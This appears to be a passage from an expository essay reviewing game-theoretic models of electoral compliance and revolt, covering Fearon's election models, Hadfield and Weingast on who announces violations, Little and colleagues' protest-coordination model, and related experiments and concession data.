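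In the model, each group also decides as if it were one person. The Tories were thousands of landowners, clergymen and officers, each of whom could have been ruined by acting before the rest. Members of a group have to trust first one another and then the other group to act, and a failure at either stage can save the ruler. Fearon's model drops both simplifications by including many citizens who each have private information.

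The game has no voting, so applying it to a lost election means treating staying in office as the violation and the incumbent's supporters as the bystanders. They may well prefer the incumbent to stay, just as B preferred its bribe, so the incumbent leaves only if enough of them would join the other side in objecting. The margin of defeat doesn't matter, because staying after losing by one vote is the same violation as staying after losing by ten million.

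### Who announces the violation?

Even when the limits on a sovereign are written down, groups can still disagree about whether he has crossed them. If a constitution forbids "arbitrary" arrest, A may think an arrest was arbitrary while B thinks the prisoner deserved it. Someone has to decide whether the arrest broke the rule, and both groups have to accept the decision.

In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) model this problem with two buyers and a seller, and they say the model also applies to citizens and a sovereign. The buyers see everything the seller does, but each has a private view of what counts as a breach of contract. Only a boycott by both buyers hurts the seller enough to deter a breach. So a buyer who thinks the seller has breached the contract has to guess whether the other buyer would agree.

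Hadfield and Weingast add an institution that publicly labels each act as a breach or not a breach. It needs no police, only common knowledge that both buyers consult it. A court can play this role, as an official called the Law Speaker did in medieval Iceland. They also cite ancient Athens, which had considerable legal order without a specialized enforcement agency.

Joining a boycott on the other buyer's behalf is costly, so each buyer will follow an institution only if its labels match their own judgment often enough to make the arrangement worthwhile. A court that always sided with one buyer would soon lose the other's support, and the boycotts would stop working. Hadfield and Weingast call this requirement universality, but in a footnote they limit it to people whose participation is essential to enforcement. The institution doesn't need to satisfy a third buyer whose boycott makes no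 difference.

Hadfield and Weingast also argue that the announcer's rulings must be public, clear, stable and general, and that its reasoning must be impersonal and open to evidence from the people affected. A buyer has to predict how the institution will treat disputes that nobody has foreseen, and has to expect the other buyer and the seller to predict the same thing, so even modest confusion can spoil the arrangement. On these grounds, they criticize earlier coordination models, including Weingast's own from 1997, for failing to explain what is distinctive about law, since a merely consistent dictator could coordinate people equally well in those models.

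*An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* (Leeson and Suarez, 2016) applies the theory of self-enforcing constitutions to the charter of 1215. The charter shows how much it can matter who announces a violation. It let the barons elect twenty-five of their own to hear complaints against King John. If he gave no redress within forty days, the twenty-five could seize his castles and lands with the help of the whole community. So the charter specified both what counted as a violation and who would announce it, but almost all of the announcers were the king's enemies. John had the pope annul the charter within about ten weeks, and the two sides went to war.

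## Why elections help citizens threaten revolt

Magna Carta left twenty-five barons to judge when the king had broken his word, while an election lets everyone judge the ruler. But a ruler who can steal can also cancel an election, and will hold one only if enough people would take to the streets over its cancellation. Fearon's 2006 working paper starts from this puzzle: if citizens can force the ruler to hold elections by threatening to revolt, why don't they skip the elections and threaten to revolt over bad government?

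Fearon thinks earlier models don't adequately explain why democracy needs elections. In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's models, for example, the rich sometimes let the poor vote to avoid a revolution, and the vote then produces the tax rate that the person with the median income wants. A dictator with the median income would choose the same rate, so nothing in those models requires an election. Fearon objects similarly to theories in which elections just give each party a turn in office, since a coin toss could do that.

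His own answer is that elections are useless if everyone can see how the ruler treats everyone else, but useful when citizens know only how they themselves have fared or can't tell a dishonest ruler from an unlucky one.

### When everyone sees what the ruler does

In the simplest model, a ruler of *n* citizens receives revenue *v* each year, gives citizen *i* an amount *x*<sub>i</sub>, and keeps the rest. This amount can stand for money or any other benefit from the government. The citizens see the whole division, and then each decides whether to protest. Protesting costs a citizen *c*. If at least *k* citizens protest, the ruler loses power and a new one takes over the next year. Everyone values a payoff next year at *δ* times the same payoff now.

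Suppose there are nine citizens, the revenue is 100, *δ* is 0.9 and a protest costs 1. Each citizen expects 10. If the ruler gives any of them less, all nine protest, as long as they have always done so before. If they have ever failed to, nobody protests again and every later ruler keeps everything. Fearon calls the unbroken record a "social consensus," but the citizens agree only about when to rebel, and each would still like a bigger share at the others' expense.

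This arrangement is an equilibrium if two conditions hold. The first keeps the ruler honest:

Σ*x*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *δv*.

The left side is the total the ruler pays out each year. A ruler who keeps paying has *v* − Σ*x*<sub>i</sub> left every year, which has a present value of (*v* − Σ*x*<sub>i</sub>)/(1 − *δ*). A ruler who steals a year's revenue gets *v* once and then falls. Paying is at least as good as stealing if the payments total no more than *δv*, which is 90 here. That allows 10 for each citizen and leaves 10 for the ruler. At this discount rate, 10 a year forever is worth 100, the same as stealing one year's revenue.

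The second condition makes each citizen willing to protest:

*x*<sub>i</sub> ≥ *c*(1 − *δ*)/*δ*.

Protesting costs *c* today and preserves a payment of *x*<sub>i</sub> in every later year, so people who get almost nothing from the government won't defend the arrangement. In the example, the smallest payment that makes protesting worthwhile is only 0.11 a year. A citizen who gets 10 a year gives up 1 to protect future payments worth 90.

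An election could not improve on this. The ruler can always take 100 and leave, so no institution can get the citizens more than 90 in total, and the threat of revolt already gets them that much. The game is roughly Weingast's with more players, and as in his, citizens defend a victim even if they profited from the theft.

The model also allows a much less equal outcome. If three protesters are enough to remove the ruler, three citizens can keep up the threat on their own and take 30 each, while the other six get nothing. Fearon compares this to dictatorships that depend on a few organized groups, such as the army and large landowners.

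### When citizens see only their own share

In a large country, people know the state of their own clinic but little about what the government has done for someone far away. Suppose each of the nine citizens sees only their own payment. The ruler can now cheat them one at a time. If the fourth citizen's payment stops, the other eight still get their 10 and see nothing wrong. The fourth can protest, but can't bring down the ruler alone.

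The citizens could get around this by treating any lone protester as proof of theft and all joining in. Fearon shows that such an equilibrium exists and gets them the same 90. It requires two rounds of protest within a year, one for the victim and one for everybody else, and a reason for the victim to go first. In the model, a victim who doesn't protest gets slightly less from that ruler from then on (9.89 instead of 10, with these numbers), which is just enough to make protesting as good as keeping quiet.

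Fearon admits that this is hard to believe for a large population, because it would mean that anyone with a placard could start a revolution. The police can clear away a very small protest before most people hear of it, and some people will protest whatever the government does. He therefore assumes that people outside a protest notice it only if at least *m* people take part, where *m* is more than one.

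With that assumption, every peaceful equilibrium is dictatorial. An equilibrium is peaceful if nobody protests as long as everyone behaves as expected, and dictatorial if the citizens get nothing. If some citizen were getting a payment in a peaceful equilibrium, the ruler could keep that payment and change nothing else. The citizen's protest would be too small for anyone to notice, so the ruler would lose nothing by keeping the payment. The same is true of every citizen, so the ruler pays none of them.

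This doesn't rule out equilibria in which some people protest every year, though these waste effort. The problem is worst for a large population with little organization and matters less in a country with a few strong organizations. A trade union can find out how its members are doing and mount a protest that everyone notices, so a handful of such groups might restrain a ruler without elections.

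### Adding a vote

Fearon then lets the ruler hold an election after dividing the revenue. If the ruler doesn't hold one, the citizens decide whether to protest. If the ruler does, everyone learns how many voted for and against, the ruler decides whether to leave, and the citizens then decide whether to protest. Citizens vote for a ruler who has given them at least the expected amount and against one who has given them less. They all protest if the ruler skips the election, or loses it and stays.

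With the vote, the citizens can again get 90 in total. Suppose first that the ruler must leave unless all nine vote yes. Each citizen gets 10, and all vote yes. If the ruler cheats the fourth citizen, that citizen only has to vote no. The count is then 8–1, and all nine revolt if the ruler tries to stay.

Under majority rule, the ruler needs five votes, so each year the ruler picks five citizens at random and gives them 18 each. The other four get nothing and vote no, and the ruler wins 5–4. A citizen's average payment is 5/9 × 18 = 10, as before, though anyone who dislikes risk would prefer a steady 10. Either rule works in the model if the citizens expect one another to rebel when the ruler breaks it.

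Citizens can coordinate a revolt more easily over a missed election than over many thefts that are hard to see. Everyone knows when an election is due, so if the ruler doesn't hold it, citizens can rebel without first agreeing on how badly the ruler has governed. The ruler holds the election for fear of that rebellion, and the vote lets citizens pool what they know.

This equilibrium relies on voters and defeated rulers acting as expected even when they are indifferent. A voter gains nothing by voting honestly, because the next ruler would pay just as much as this one. Under the unanimity rule, a single dishonest vote could therefore remove a ruler who had paid everyone in full. A defeated ruler gets zero from either leaving or waiting for the revolt. The ruler's indifference is easy to remove by making a quiet exit slightly better than a forced one, as the pension did for the ten citizens'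 ruler.

It is also odd that no ruler in this model ever loses. The ruler knows exactly how much it takes to win and provides it. The theory can explain why losers leave office only if honest rulers sometimes lose.

### When bad luck looks like theft

Fearon's third model adds bad luck. To set aside the problem of coordination, he uses a single citizen, or a group that can act as one, who can remove the ruler alone at a cost of *c*. Whatever the ruler pays reaches the citizen with probability *α*. Otherwise there is a drought or a recession and the citizen gets nothing. The citizen can't see what the ruler paid, so a citizen who gets nothing can't tell whether the ruler kept the money or it was lost to bad luck.

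Let *v* be 100, *α* 0.8, *δ* 0.9 and *c* 10. Without a vote, the citizen has to rebel after every bad year, because otherwise the ruler could steal the money and blame the weather. Even an honest ruler then loses office one year in five. That makes honesty less valuable to the ruler, who has to keep more of the revenue to find it worthwhile. The most the ruler will pay is *vαδ*, or 72. The citizen receives this in four years out of five and spends 10 on a revolt in the fifth, for an average of

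0.8 × 72 − 0.2 × 10 = 55.6.

Now suppose the citizen can announce "Stay" or "Leave" after seeing how the year went. Economists call this announcement cheap talk because it is free to make and binds nobody. The citizen says "Leave" after a bad year and rebels only if the ruler ignores it. The ruler leaves, since a revolt would remove them anyway. The payment is still 72, but the revolts stop, and the citizen's average rises to 57.6.

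| | Ruler pays | Citizen revolts | Citizen's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen can see what the ruler pays | 90 | never | 72 |
| Citizen can't see it, no vote | 72 | after every bad year | 55.6 |
| Citizen can't see it, with a vote | 72 | never | 57.6 |

The citizen loses 16.4 because they can't see what the ruler pays, and the vote recovers only 2 of that. A vote doesn't help the citizen tell theft from bad luck, so honest rulers still lose office after bad years and keep more in the meantime. The vote does save the cost of fighting. If a revolt cost 100 instead of 10, the citizen would average 57.6 with a vote and 37.6 without one.

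The vote also makes some threats credible that otherwise wouldn't be. With these numbers, a citizen without a vote won't rebel if a revolt costs more than about 185, and so gets nothing from any ruler. With a vote, the limit is about 518. The result can "draw a line in the sand," in Fearon's phrase, because future rulers can see whether the citizen enforced an order to leave. A citizen who backs down once therefore loses all credibility with them. But future rulers never learn about a bad year that the citizen let pass, so some of the advantage of voting comes from an assumption about what they can see.

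The 2006 draft doesn't finish its proof that 55.6 is the most the citizen can get without a vote. The size of the gain from a vote depends on that proof, but the 57.6 figure does not.

These models and formulas come from the working paper. Fearon's 2011 article gives the election calendar and the vote tally the same roles. It also covers two other cases: a defeated faction that controls the army and would rather fight than accept the loss, and fraud too subtle to set off a revolt.

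In the working paper's third model, the whole gain from elections goes to the citizen, because the ruler keeps 28 a year and has a one in five chance of losing office each year with or without a vote. The 2011 article also gives the ruler a reason to want elections. It compares fair elections with what Fearon calls an "accountable autocratic" equilibrium, in which the ruler provides public goods but damaging rebellions break out from time to time. If organizations can observe and announce how discontented people are, the ruler may prefer to commit to fair elections.

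### Ballots that don't count fighters

In the earlier example of nine citizens under majority rule, suppose it takes seven of them to bring down the ruler. The ruler cheats one of the five paid supporters, loses the election 5–4 and refuses to leave office. If each vote against the ruler meant one citizen willing to fight, as in Londregan and Vindigni's model, the ruler would be safe, because only five of the required seven would fight.

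In Fearon's equilibrium all nine rebel, including the four who received 18 this year and voted for the ruler. They rebel because they expect nothing from any future ruler if this one goes unpunished. Protesting costs 1, and the income it protects, an average of 10 a year from next year on, is worth 90.

A 5–4 defeat and a 9–0 defeat therefore lead to the same revolt. So does canceling the next election after winning this one 9–0. Fearon even allows that opinion polls could in principle replace the tally as a report on the ruler, as long as citizens would rebel against a ruler who stopped them. (If no crowd could remove the ruler, a canceled election would be just as obvious, but nobody could punish it.)

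This answers the objection that voters aren't soldiers, but only if the incumbent's own voters turn against him. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, distinguishes three kinds of citizen. "Conditional defenders" will resist a breach of the rules if they expect enough others to join them. Free riders value democracy but would rather someone else defended it. Antidemocratic partisans tolerate breaches by their own side.

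Fearon's nine citizens are all conditional defenders. If most of the incumbent's voters were partisans, only the people who voted against the incumbent could be expected to resist, and the margin would matter after all. The tally would then be a rough count of potential fighters, much as it is in Londregan and Vindigni's theory. Which theory describes a country better may depend on how partisan its voters are. Ingham argues that polarization can also weaken resistance through beliefs alone, because defenders will stay home if they fear that partisans have become too numerous.

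Citizens can also threaten revolt against a lawful winner. Ingham points out that people who sincerely believed Donald Trump had won the 2020 election acted as the theory would predict when they resisted Joe Biden's taking office. Most voters learn how an election was conducted only from other people's reports, so a defeated incumbent with a trusting audience can persuade many of them that the other side broke the rules.

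### Who would notice one absence?

Unlike the ten citizens in the first example, these nine gain nothing extra by joining a march that succeeds, so anyone who thinks it would succeed without them is tempted to free-ride. Fearon's answer is that the citizens have a collective reputation to protect. They expect that if even one of them stays home, the consensus will break and every later ruler will keep everything. A citizen who stays home would therefore save 1 but lose 90.

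Keeping track of one another in this way might work for nine people but not for nine million. Fearon himself asks, "in a very large population who would notice if I stayed home?" He shows that not everyone has to march, since citizens could keep a list of at least *k* people whose turn it is to rebel if something goes wrong. But those people would still have to believe that others would notice if they were missing.

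He offers two solutions. One treats the "citizens" as organized groups that have already solved the problem among their own members. The other relies on safety in numbers. If a person loses nothing by protesting once *k* people are protesting, the second condition no longer applies and nobody needs a reputation to protect.

The second suggestion implies that people should be keener to protest when they expect a large turnout. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in Hong Kong. They asked more than 1,200 university students whether they planned to join the annual July 1 march against authoritarian rule, and how many of their classmates they thought would go. The day before the march, they told a random subset how many classmates were actually planning to go. Students who had guessed too low raised their estimates of turnout and became less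 likely to march, while those who had guessed too high did the reverse.

Cantoni and colleagues list Fearon's 2011 article among the models that assume the reverse. The students' behavior is easier to reconcile with the working paper, in which citizens would also rather let others march. It does suggest that fear of losing a collective reputation wasn't strong enough to overcome that preference in Hong Kong. But the march was held every year as part of a long movement, the city's government then protected rights of association and expression, and missing one march was unlikely to decide anything. Cantoni and colleagues think people may behave differently in a single protest that will end with either the dictator overthrown or the movement crushed. A revolt over a stolen election is closer to that case than to the yearly march.

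Another experiment in Hong Kong suggests that people may have reasons to turn out that don't depend on the whole country noticing. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020) used indirect incentives to get randomly chosen students to attend one protest. These students were more likely to attend again a year later, though their political beliefs and preferences hadn't changed. Habit could explain this, and so could friends, because the people a student marched with last year might notice if she stayed home.

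Laboratory experiments on Weingast's game test the reputation argument more directly, because the same players meet repeatedly and can lose one another's trust. In *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2014) found that repetition alone was far from enough to stop leaders from taking their subordinates' money, and that the subordinates' ability to communicate was critical. In their earlier experiment with a one-off game, leaders left everyone alone only 7 percent of the time when subordinates couldn't send messages. When subordinates could send non-binding messages about whether they meant to resist, this rose to between 25 and 37 percent, depending on the kind of communication.

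The experiments give some support to the idea that cheap talk can restrain a ruler, although leaders still took advantage of someone in most games. But the messages were about resistance itself, while a ballot in Fearon's model reports how the ruler has governed. The experiments don't show that such a report would work as well.

Laboratory experiments also cast some doubt on treating citizens as organized groups. When Cason and Mui replaced every individual in the repeated game with a group, the subordinates resisted no more often, and the leaders divided and exploited them just as much. Deciding as a group did not by itself make subordinates more willing to help a victim, though these small groups lacked the member loyalty and strike funds of a real union.

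### When nobody expects a revolt

Even with elections, Fearon's models have an equilibrium in which nobody ever rebels. If each citizen expects the others not to rebel, a ruler can lose an election 9–0 and remain in office, or hold no election at all. Elections make a better outcome possible, but citizens reach it only if they already expect one another to defend the result.

The models don't explain where that expectation comes from. They also imply that a single failure to rebel destroys it forever, so a country that had once put up with a dictator could never become a democracy.

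Many countries have done so, often at about the same time. Between 1989 and 1992, the share of the world's countries that were democracies rose from about a third to almost half. Fearon counts 31 transitions in those four years, 13 of them in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. He doubts that so many countries happened to reach the right level of income or equality at once, and thinks it more likely that people who saw crowds succeed abroad came to expect the same at home. He doesn't claim that his models, which don't include foreign countries, explain this. The end of the Cold War also changed which governments could count on foreign support, which could have produced some of the clustering even without imitation.

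Expectations can also weaken without an obvious failure to rebel. Ingham argues that this happens when officials do things that many people think break the rules but that may not. In 2016, for example, US Senate Republicans refused to hold hearings on Merrick Garland, President Obama's Supreme Court nominee. Some citizens saw this as a breach of a constitutional norm, and others saw it as an ordinary use of the Senate's power. Each side could conclude from the other's reaction that its opponents cared more about winning than about the rules.

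After enough murky disputes like this, citizens who would once have resisted a canceled election together may no longer trust one another to turn out. Ingham's article supports this with argument and examples, and he suggests survey experiments that could test it. If he is right, people may not protest even when the electoral calendar makes a breach obvious to everyone.

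## When a vote share decides whether the incumbent yields

In Fearon's models, citizens can always either enforce an election result or let the ruler ignore it, regardless of how much the vote reveals. In the model that Little and colleagues set out in January 2013, citizens may have that choice after some elections but not others. They are more likely to have it when the vote reveals a lot about the incumbent's popularity. A 50 percent rule can reliably bind the incumbent only when citizens have that choice.

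The vote has no legal force in this model. Nobody's payoff depends on who won, and the incumbent can leave after winning or stay after losing. The tally only gives everyone some idea of how popular the incumbent is and therefore how many people might protest.

### From hidden popularity to protest

The incumbent has an average popularity *ω* that nobody can observe. Each citizen's feeling about the incumbent, *θ*, equals *ω* plus or minus an individual difference. It is positive if they like the incumbent and negative if they don't. Citizens know only their own *θ*, but they can infer a little about other people's from it. Someone who dislikes the incumbent has some reason to think that others do too.

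The election then produces a result that everyone sees:

*e* = *ω* + *x* + noise.

Here *x* is the amount that fraud adds to the result, and the noise represents accidents such as an unrepresentative turnout. In the basic model everyone knows *x* and subtracts it, so the fraud misleads no one. An extension makes the amount of fraud uncertain and adds observers' reports on it.

The incumbent now chooses whether to yield. Yielding ends the game and gives the incumbent a payoff of *y*, between 0 and 1. If the incumbent stands firm, the citizens decide whether to protest, and the incumbent gets 1 − *ρ*, where *ρ* is the share of citizens who protest. The incumbent therefore yields when the expected share is above 1 − *y*. The assumption here is that protest hurts the incumbent. "Citizens" means only the people who might plausibly protest, so half of them could be a small part of the population.

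Compared with staying home, a citizen who protests against an incumbent who has stood firm gets

−*bθ* − *c* − *k*(1 − *ρ*).

The first term is the satisfaction of protesting against an incumbent one dislikes. Little and colleagues interpret *b* as polarization, because a higher *b* magnifies the differences between people who like the incumbent and people who don't. The cost *c* is the same in any crowd, and includes lost wages and standing in the cold. The last term is the danger of protesting, which is greatest in a tiny crowd and disappears if everyone protests. Nobody protests to change the outcome, since one person makes no difference in a large crowd.

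Suppose *b* is 1, *c* is 0.5 and *k* is 4. These values are illustrative, and the results below are calculated from Little and colleagues' equation, not reported by them. A citizen whose feeling is −4.5 or lower will protest even alone, while one above −0.5 will stay home even if everyone else protests. Between those values, the decision depends on how many others the citizen expects to protest. At −2.5, for example, a citizen will join if at least half of the others do.

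### One crowd size or two

In equilibrium, everyone whose feeling is below some cutoff *t* protests and everyone above it stays home. A citizen exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent, which gives the condition

(*bt* + *c* + *k*)/*k* = Φ(√*τ* (*t* − *m*)).

The left side is the share of protesters the cutoff citizen needs before joining, and the right side is the share that citizen expects. Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. *m* is the public estimate of the incumbent's popularity, a weighted average of what everyone believed before the election and the result after subtracting expected fraud. The precision term *τ* sets how steep the curve is.

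On a graph with the cutoff along the bottom, the left side is a straight line with slope *b*/*k*, and the right side is a curve whose steepest slope is √(*τ*/2π). If the line is steeper than the curve ever gets, they cross once, and there is one equilibrium whatever the election result. If instead

*b*/*k* < √(*τ*/2π),

they cross three times for some results. The middle crossing is unstable, because a few more protesters than expected would attract others until the crowd reached the larger size. That leaves two stable equilibria, one with a large protest and one with a small one.

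The precision of a quantity is 1 divided by its variance, so a precise election result is one with little noise. If *a* is the precision of private feelings, and *P* is the precision of what people believed beforehand plus the precision of the result, Little and colleagues' formula simplifies to

*τ* = *aP*²/((*P* + *a*)(*P* + 2*a*)).

Let the prior belief and private feelings both have precision 1. An uninformative election adds no precision, so *P* is 1, *τ* is 1/6, and there can be two equilibria only if *b*/*k* is below about 0.16. If the result has precision 9, *P* is 10, *τ* is about 0.76, and the bound rises to about 0.35. In the example *b*/*k* is 0.25, so there can be two equilibria after the precise election but not after the uninformative one.

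Suppose the public estimate of popularity is −2.5. Such a low value is fairly plausible, since potential protesters probably dislike the incumbent more than the average voter does. In the only equilibrium after the uninformative election, half the citizens are expected to protest. After the precise election, either about 5 percent or about 95 percent are expected to protest, even though their grievances and costs are the same.

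The difference comes from what people with unusual opinions can infer. In the large protest, the cutoff citizen has a fairly mild feeling of about −0.8. This person can tell from the precise result that about 94 percent of the others are angrier, so if people this mild are expected to join, the crowd will be huge and joining is safe. In the small protest, the cutoff is about −4.2, and even somebody that furious can tell that nearly everyone else is calmer. Without an informative result, both would rely more on their own feelings to guess what others think, and would be much less sure of the crowd's size.

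### Where the 50 percent rule can hold

To apply this to an electoral law, we need to convert *e* into a vote share. Little and colleagues point out that any conversion works as long as a more popular incumbent gets more votes. Suppose a result of −2.5 corresponds to 50 percent of the vote, −3.5 to 16 percent, and −1.5 to 84 percent. Let *y* be 0.5, so that the incumbent yields if more than half of the citizens are expected to protest. Suppose also that everyone expected the incumbent's popularity to be −2.5 before the vote.

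The table compares a noisy election, whose result has precision 1, with one of precision 9. The noisy election always has one equilibrium because its bound is about 0.23.

| Fixed cost of protest, *c* | Noisy election: incumbent yields below | Precise election: citizens can enforce any threshold from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| 0.6 | 42% | 36% to 56% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 21% to 38% |

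In the first row, the noisy election matches majority rule only by coincidence. A slightly higher cost of protest moves the threshold to 42 percent, so an incumbent who lost with 45 percent would stay in office. The threshold would also move if people had a different opinion of the incumbent before the election. Little and colleagues call this pattern "semi-democratic" because a bad enough result removes the incumbent, but the law doesn't determine what counts as bad enough. In Algeria, for instance, an Islamist opposition party clearly won the first round of the 1991 parliamentary elections, and the army then cancelled the second round.

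The vote share an incumbent needs to stay in office can also be higher than a legal majority, so an incumbent who wins a legal majority may still have to leave. Little and colleagues interpret the falls of Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and Eduard Shevardnadze in Georgia this way. Both men at first claimed to have won.

The law can affect the outcome after the precise election. For any result between 40 and 60 percent, both the large and the small protest are equilibria, so the citizens need some way to choose between them. A law that requires an incumbent with less than half the vote to leave provides a focal point. Everyone, including the incumbent, expects the large protest at 49 percent and the small one at 51 percent. The incumbent therefore yields at 49 percent, and the large protest never happens. When the cost rises to 0.6, the range moves but still includes 50 percent, and the incumbent's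 behavior doesn't change.

Mathematically, citizens could enforce a threshold of 45 or 55 percent just as well as the legal one. Little and colleagues argue that people find it more natural to coordinate against lawbreakers. They add that majority rule may suit citizens better than other thresholds because it lets popular leaders stay in office without protests, which are burdensome.

Outside the range, the law has no influence. An incumbent with 30 percent of the vote would face a large protest even if the constitution let the incumbent stay. The protest would be small against one with 70 percent, even if the constitution required 75. The model therefore partly supports Londregan and Vindigni, who argue that numbers decide, since they do in lopsided elections. It also partly supports Fearon, who argues that a narrow defeat binds as firmly as a crushing one, because close elections turn on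 expectations about the rule.

The last row of the table shows how a rule can become unenforceable. With a cost of 1, perhaps because employers have started dismissing anyone seen at a demonstration, the highest threshold the citizens can enforce is 38 percent. At 49 percent the large protest is no longer an equilibrium, because too few people would join even if they expected a big turnout. The incumbent can then stay, even though the law hasn't changed and everyone believes the count.

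The effect depends on which penalty the government raises. Suppose *c* stays at 0.5 and the government makes small protests more dangerous, raising *k* from 4 to 5. For a citizen who expects half of the others to come, this is as discouraging as raising *c* to 1. Yet the range of enforceable thresholds becomes 12 to 53 percent, which still includes the legal one, because people who expect an enormous crowd hardly care how the police treat small ones. In this model, a government that wants to ignore a narrow defeat therefore does better to penalize every protester than to make small protests more dangerous.

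### When people ignore one another

A higher *b* makes the straight line steeper and narrows the range of thresholds that citizens can enforce. If *b* were 2 in the example, *b*/*k* would be 0.5, and there would be only one equilibrium even after the precise election. Polarized citizens decide whether to march mainly by how much they loathe or love the incumbent, rather than by what they expect of each other, so a shared rule could affect few people's choices.

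Ingham worried that polarization keeps democracy's defenders from protesting. In Little and colleagues' model, polarization doesn't necessarily make protest smaller, but it makes protest less responsive to whether the incumbent has crossed the legal line.

In everyday use, polarization can also mean that opinions are further apart, which has a similar effect here. If the spread of private feelings doubles, so that their precision is 1/4, the bound for the precise election falls from 0.35 to 0.19, and the 50 percent rule in the example is no longer enforceable.

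The January draft also states that a sufficiently informative election always makes two equilibria possible, but the formula for *τ* contradicts this. As the election becomes perfectly informative, *τ* approaches but never exceeds the precision of private feelings. With that precision at 1, the bound never exceeds 0.40, so a country where *b*/*k* is 0.5 can't enforce a legal threshold however informative its elections are. Even if everybody knows the incumbent's exact popularity, people still differ in how they feel, and when *b* is high those differences determine who marches.

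At the other extreme, if *b*/*k* is below 0.16 in the example, two equilibria can exist even when the election reveals nothing. Citizens could then use a meaningless number to choose between them. Little and colleagues acknowledge that an informative result isn't always necessary. They also warn that their model often has one equilibrium where a more realistic model, in which the incumbent has private information or the protests repeat, would have several. The sharp division between noisy and precise elections may result partly from the model's simplicity.

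### Waiting to see the crowd

In the version dated December 2013, Little and colleagues give the incumbent a second chance to yield, after seeing the size of the protest. (The January draft has this only as an extension.) Leaving at that point is worth *y* − *γρ*, where *γ* is a number smaller than *y*, so protest does less damage to an incumbent who gives in than to one who doesn't. The incumbent leaves after the protest if

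*ρ* > (1 − *y*)/(1 − *γ*).

If *y* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.2, the protest has to exceed 62.5 percent before the incumbent does better to leave. If 60 percent turn out, staying is worth 0.40 and leaving is worth 0.38, although conceding on election night would have been worth 0.5. An incumbent can therefore do better by continuing a fight that was a mistake to start.

A second chance makes it tempting for the incumbent to wait, mostly after a noisy election. In the earlier example with 50 percent of the vote, the noisy result leaves about a two-thirds chance that between 24 and 76 percent of citizens will protest, so the incumbent may well hold on in the hope of a small protest. After the precise result, if everyone expects the large protest, there is about a two-thirds chance that between 92 and 98 percent will protest, so the incumbent has nothing to wait for and leaves at once.

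This matches the contrast that interests Little and colleagues. Milošević and Shevardnadze left only after crowds filled the streets, while George H. W. Bush in 1992 and Nicolas Sarkozy in 2012 conceded promptly after clear defeats. Orbán's quick concession also fits, though other motives could explain it just as well.

The later version also changes the citizens' payoffs, which now depend on whether the protest removes the incumbent and no longer on the danger of protesting in a small crowd. Citizens who detest the incumbent still protest regardless, and those who object only mildly never do, but the moderates between them join if they think success is likely enough. A very precise election can make the moderates almost certain of success or almost certain of failure, depending on what they expect of one another. With these payoffs, an informative enough election always makes two equilibria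 possible for some results. The later version no longer has the result on polarization, and how much the election reveals becomes the main difference between democratic and semi-democratic turnover.

Little and colleagues also use this version to answer the political scientist Jason Brownlee, who argued that bad election results reflect a regime's weakness but don't bring it down. In the model, a bad result does reflect weakness, but moderates also learn from it that others are likely to protest, so some who would otherwise have stayed home join them.

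### Doubts about the count

In the model so far, everyone agrees on how much noise to expect in the result. Duley and Gai (2024), in *Electoral Integrity, the Concession of Power, and the Disciplining Role of Protests*, extend the model to citizens who aren't sure how the result came about. They give the distribution of election results "fat tails," so very large errors are much more likely than under a normal distribution. Someone whose own opinion is far from the announced result then tends to blame the electoral process for the gap, and becomes unsure how that opinion compares with other people's.

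The earlier example shows why this would weaken the threat of protest. The large protest depended on a person with a feeling of −0.8 being convinced that 94 percent of the others were angrier. If this person distrusts the count and guesses that only about half are angrier, they will expect a crowd much too small to be worth joining. Other people with mild objections reason the same way, so the large protest does not happen.

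Duley and Gai conclude that electoral rules in advanced democracies are less resilient than Little and colleagues' model suggests. University of Auckland's *Why do some politicians cling to power after electoral defeat?* (2023) lists gerrymandering, foreign interference, social media campaigns and lawsuits over the voting process among the things that can cast doubt on a result. An incumbent who expects to lose narrowly may therefore gain from spreading such doubts. Leaving people unsure what they can learn about their neighbors from the count could be enough, even if no one is persuaded that the incumbent really won.

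The opposition can try to persuade people too. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) models a regime's propaganda and an opposition leader's counterpropaganda in a related game, where neither side knows how many committed activists there are. The paper isn't about elections, but a disputed election is an obvious occasion for both.

*Presidential Election Concessions*, from Stanford's CDDRL, describes political scientist Anne Meng's data on 638 election observations in 107 countries between 1980 and 2020. Losing candidates usually concede in established democracies and more often refuse, or say nothing, in autocracies. Explicit concessions are associated with fewer protests and less violence after the election. Little and colleagues' model predicts both patterns, but so would a theory in which leaders in established democracies simply believe in the rules. Meng also cautions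 that clean elections might explain both the concessions and the reduced unrest.

Meng also finds that losing incumbents concede more often than losing challengers. But incumbents who are willing to rig an election may never appear among the losers, so this doesn't show that incumbents are especially law-abiding. Concessions are more likely when the winning margin is between 5 and 10 percent, although the size of the defeat shouldn't matter under a 50 percent rule that everyone trusted. Very close counts are easier to dispute, which may partly explain this. A concession at one election also doesn't guarantee one at the next. This fits poorly with a habit of obedience that only grows stronger, but we would expect it if the rule holds only while protest is safe and easy enough and people trust the count.

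## Compliance without revolt: winning later and sharing power

A losing incumbent may also concede because another election is due in a few years, and the chance of winning it may be worth more than a fight. Orbán had already come back once after a defeat, and Przeworski argues that the hope of returning to office can sustain a democracy. Citizens don't have to threaten anyone, but force still matters because each party compares its prospects at the polls with what it could gain by fighting the other party.

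### What a chance of winning is worth

Przeworski sketched the argument in a 1991 book, and Fearon turned it into a short model. Two parties compete for an office worth 1 per term. One of them wins each election with probability *p*, so it expects *p* per term from democracy. It could instead try to seize power for good. It would succeed with probability *q*, but fighting would destroy a share *α* of what the office is worth, so it expects (1 − *α*)*q* per term from a fight. It prefers elections if

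*p* ≥ (1 − *α*)*q*.

The other party wins elections with probability 1 − *p* and fights with probability 1 − *q*. It prefers elections if 1 − *p* ≥ (1 − *α*)(1 − *q*). Putting the two conditions together gives

(1 − *α*)*q* ≤ *p* ≤ (1 − *α*)*q* + *α*.

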